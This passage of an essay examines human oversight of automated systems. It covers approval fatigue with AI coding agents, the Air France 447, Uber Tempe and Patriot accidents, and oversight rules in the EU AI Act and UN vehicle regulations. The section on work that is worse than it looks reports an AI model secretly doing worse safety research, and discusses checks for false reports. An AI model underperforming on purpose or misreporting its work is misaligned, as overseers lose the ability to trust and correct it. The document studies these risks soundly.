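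But complacent users could produce the same figures. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts because the agent is slow hasn't necessarily checked its work. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

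The logs would need to show how users respond when something is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several useful measures, and the timing of interruptions would be another:

| What to record | Sign of careful supervision | Sign of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a review | Longer for complex work | Short however complex the work |
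| Requests for more information | More when the stakes are high | None, even when the stakes are high |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Unrelated to its errors |
| Deliberately planted errors | User catches most of them | User misses them, especially late in a session |

Planted errors give the clearest evidence, because researchers know how many there were to find. With the other measures, a user who rarely objects might be inattentive or have an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

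Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. An engineer judged on review time could leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it, much as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel without looking at the road.

### A person as a consent button

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval requests can weaken the abilities users need to judge them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Doing less of the work also erodes the user's skill and knowledge, as Bainbridge warned. Ghosh more bluntly described the person as a biological tool for giving consent, in remarks reported by Kopalnia Wiedzy.

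The agent might then get worse. If developers train it on approvals as evidence of good work, they could reward confident summaries that tired people accept quickly.

The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that people approve requests without checking them properly. The evidence that this erodes skill is much weaker, because the colonoscopy studies conflict. The training loop is a plausible risk that Mitchell and colleagues describe but do not demonstrate.

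They propose asking for approval less often and making each request require some thought. An organisation would set limits within which the agent may act freely, let automated checks handle whatever needs no judgement, and group related changes so a person can review them together. Before approving something important, the user might have to record their own view or answer a question, such as what assumption the approval rests on. The organisation would also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

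Nobody has tested this whole combination, but part of it is supported by experiments in which people had to decide before seeing an AI's advice. The time it takes depends on how often the software asks a question. An engineer who spent 30 seconds on each answer would spend 50 minutes a day if asked about 100 requests, and two and a half minutes if asked only about five important ones.

Anthropic's automated checker also reduces the number of requests, so the two approaches are partly compatible. People might direct their remaining attention to reviewing plans. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may engage more with a plan because they can see what it is for, though they may also reject plans simply because they want something different.

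### Regret after delegating

People may want to be asked about an action even when the agent would do it well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and other programs. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales.

In one task, students had the agent write an email to a professor and send it. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others, which included finding a file and comparing internships. Their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm. One had explicitly told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

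Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorisation. It also appeared in a scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. Trust was lowest for the email, which the researchers suggest was because sending it was irreversible and visible to someone else. The study can't separate these two causes. The students also rated the email task as the least successful, so some of their lower trust may reflect the quality of the emails.

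The study still suggests that requests before irreversible actions are worth keeping. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API were irreversible. If agents asked only before those actions, people would see about one request for every 125 actions, few enough that they might read each one.

### Work that is worse than it looks

Permission requests can stop an agent from doing something harmful, but they do little to reveal that it has done a job badly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it had done so. An operator who judges an agent by visible effort, such as a long log or a confident summary, can't adjust her trust to account for such lapses. After seeing the agent work well on ordinary programming, she may reasonably expect the same quality on a safety project.

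Usage records would not reveal the problem either, because they contain only the errors somebody noticed. If the operator accepts the poor work, the log shows a completed task and a satisfied user. The log also doesn't show what she would have produced without the agent, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the agent helped.

Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, and giving the agent tasks it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. These checks could catch a false report, but an agent can describe its actions accurately and still do mediocre work. To detect mediocre work, an organisation would need to mix in tasks with known solutions and compare the agent's results across different kinds of work. This is harder for research, where often nobody yet knows what a good result looks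 like.

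## Accident investigations and rules on human oversight

Accident investigations, unlike usage logs, can often show why somebody missed an error. Investigators also examine how the operators had trained and why the designers relied on them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers found two years later. The captain had gone to rest at about 2:00, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

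| Time (UTC) | What the automation did | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors | Disconnection warning, false airspeeds, two brief stall warnings | One co-pilot took control and raised the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling | Fault messages, none of which clearly showed that the airspeeds disagreed | The other called out the loss of airspeed, then noticed the climb and asked him to descend |
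| 2:10:51 | Sounded the stall warning for 54 seconds | The warning, shaking, and guidance bars suggesting a slight climb | The pilot flying added full thrust and kept raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | Stopped the stall warning | The aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returned, but nobody identified the stall |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ended | Warnings to pull up from the sea | |

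A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. But the computers treated the angle readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

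The crew noticed the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds but failed to work out what was happening. Casner and colleagues also found this pattern in their simulator. The BEA attributes the crew's failure to surprise, confusing displays and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and does not list complacency among the causes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB combined the car's data with video of the operator:

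| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
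| 1.2 | Recognised the danger but held back its response for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

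Streetlights lit the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time. The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

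The investigators themselves used the term "automation complacency". They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But they also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Five months before the crash, the company had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars.

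The evidence that the automation made her complacent is also indirect. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, but drivers of ordinary cars watch their phones too. Earlier in the drive, when the system warned that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. In the crash, the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first, on the night of 22 March:

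1. A British Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was not replying. The likeliest reason was a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
2. The Patriot's computer matched the flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.
3. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the transponder and got no reply.
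4. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The British inquiry found that the computer's classification criteria were far too broad and that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

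On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

An American general blamed a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot missile operators and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the laboratory team's finding that tests had already shown the system could misclassify aircraft, but operators were not taught this and were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against putting too much blame on operators who did what they had been trained to do. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at tracking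 aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 4,500, it would have reported about nine aircraft as missiles, as many as the real missiles. Operators who trusted its missile warnings would then have been wrong about half the time, even with more than 99.9% of friendly sorties classified correctly.

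### What accident reports can't measure

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate looks high per engagement but low per sortie. Two of 11 engagements by US batteries (18%) hit friendly aircraft, or about one shoot-down per 20,000 coalition sorties. Neither figure measures how often a crew saw a false missile symbol and correctly held fire.

The same gap affects the Tempe investigation. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving. In one, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. An operator who swerved and hit nothing would not appear in a list of crashes, so the list can't be used to count the collisions operators prevented.

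Studying only accidents can also make an ordinary mistake seem decisive. The BEA examined earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed. Those crews had repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure, but their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had taken this to mean that the risk was under control. The Air France 447 crew's failure to apply the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the crash.

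Hindsight is another problem for investigators, who already know which signal mattered when they read the timeline. In the Air France 447 cockpit, a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The recorder also did not store the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying, so investigators had to infer part of what he saw. Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking what a typical person would have noticed. In the Tempe crash investigation, the NTSB considered that drivers on a bend tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive operator might have missed the pedestrian at first.

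### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the human operator nearest to it can take the blame, even with little control over what happened. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's argument, the person instead protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. Air France 447 was one of Elish's main examples.

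The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had no control over the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to send operators out alone, but she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. It can therefore be fair to blame her for looking at her phone, but unfair to blame only her.

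AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus in May 2026, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The court's wording goes further than the findings of the BEA, which lists the pilots' control inputs among the events that led to the crash. However, the BEA investigates to prevent further accidents and does not decide who is liable.

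### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

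These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Software that marks aneurysms would normally fall under the later date. A company that has put a system on the market by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

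Article 14 would not have applied directly to any of the three accidents, even if it had been in force. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. The July amendment put machinery under a similar arrangement.

Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could add a warning about automation bias and a stop button without showing that anyone uses the button in time.

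### Rules for cars and cockpits

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that drive a car along a motorway. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds, unless there is a severe fault, and then begin bringing itself to a stop. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who took 25.7 seconds to take over, would therefore have been in a car that was already slowing down or had stopped. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must plan for a driver who doesn't respond, whereas Uber's test car relied on its operator in an emergency. The regulation still can't help with a hazard that the car fails to recognise.

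UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that the driver must supervise. It requires the car to monitor the driver's attention and to warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds. The Tempe operator's last glance down lasted about five seconds, so a warning under this rule would have come too late to help. But earlier in the drive she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and a warning then might have changed her behavior.

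A UN working party has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to present evidence that their systems are safe and to keep monitoring them on the road. New UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about January 2027.

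Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could rest while the other flies alone, with automation replacing the resting pilot. A study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that this would be as safe in today's cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. EASA has since turned to studying more advanced cockpits.

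Air France 447 partly supports both sides of that debate. The second co-pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, which the BEA judged would have been enough in the short term. A lone pilot would not have had that help, but the crash also shows that a second and even a third pilot can fail to correct the first.

### Can people provide the oversight that laws require?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that most rely on oversight that people can't reliably provide. It also argued that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, then shift the blame to the overseer when it fails. Green proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended.

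The experiments on missed machine errors support Green's first point, and the Patriot crews show that a human decision may add little when training teaches people to trust the machine. But oversight also has purposes other than catching errors as they happen.

If software wrongly refuses a man a disability benefit because it misread his medical record, he needs an official who can listen to him, look at new evidence and reverse the decision. This official has days instead of seconds and sees the case because someone has objected to it, so the task is much easier than watching thousands of mostly correct decisions for a rare mistake. Requiring the official to give reasons also makes someone answerable for the result. A law can place duties on the designer as well as the overseer, as Article 14 does.

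This reply is strong for decisions that an official can reverse, but not for irreversible ones such as shooting down a Tornado jet. It also depends on the official having real authority. An official who must approve 200 refusals a day, and needs a manager's permission to overturn one, is in a moral crumple zone, where they can be blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

Regulators could apply Green's proposal before approving a system where a mistake could kill someone within seconds. The manufacturer would plant errors during full-length shifts worked by ordinary trained operators, and report how many the operators caught in time. If the operators missed too many, the manufacturer would have to make the system safe without relying on them.
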